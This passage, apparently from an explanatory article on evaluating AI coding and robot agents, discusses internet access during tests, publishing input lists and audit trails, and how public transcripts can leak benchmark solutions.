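Programmers look things up, so testing an agent without internet access may underestimate how well it would perform at work. In CAISI's evaluations, agents used the internet mostly to install software packages and sometimes to read documentation. CAISI now runs its programming tests fully offline, but its cybersecurity tests allow package installation and access to a list of approved sites. Jain agrees that broad access can be part of what a test measures. He prefers tasks from private projects because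 their fixes are not on the public web, so an agent can use its ordinary tools without finding the answer.

The objection is weaker for robots in simulators. A physical robot has no simulator to query, so cutting off the agent's access to one makes the test more realistic. The objection does apply if organizers also remove something a real robot would have, such as a depth camera or a map its owner had installed. In that case, the standard observation is defined incorrectly, and the organizers should add the missing input to it for everyone.

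### Publishing the inputs

CAISI had been running SWE-bench Verified with internet access while other evaluators ran it without. It discovered this by reading their transcripts, because the benchmark's documentation did not clearly state which setting to use. A published input list would have shown the difference immediately. For a simulator benchmark, the list should name each field, its source and its precision, and state what files and networks the agent can access. It should also report any channel the auditors replaced, with the change in score and its margin of error.

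*Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) proposes the norm "no leaderboard without an audit trail". The trail would include the results of leakage checks and a second score on any cleaner subset of the tasks. Public transcripts also help when a leak is found later. SWE-bench's organizers had kept theirs online, so when users discovered the leak in the version history, they could assess how it had affected earlier results.

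Publishing full transcripts can leak solutions, because future agents may train on the transcripts or look up answers in them. CAISI suggests releasing a representative sample, or sharing solutions only on request. Publishing the list of inputs avoids this risk, because the list describes the kinds of information an agent received without revealing the answers.
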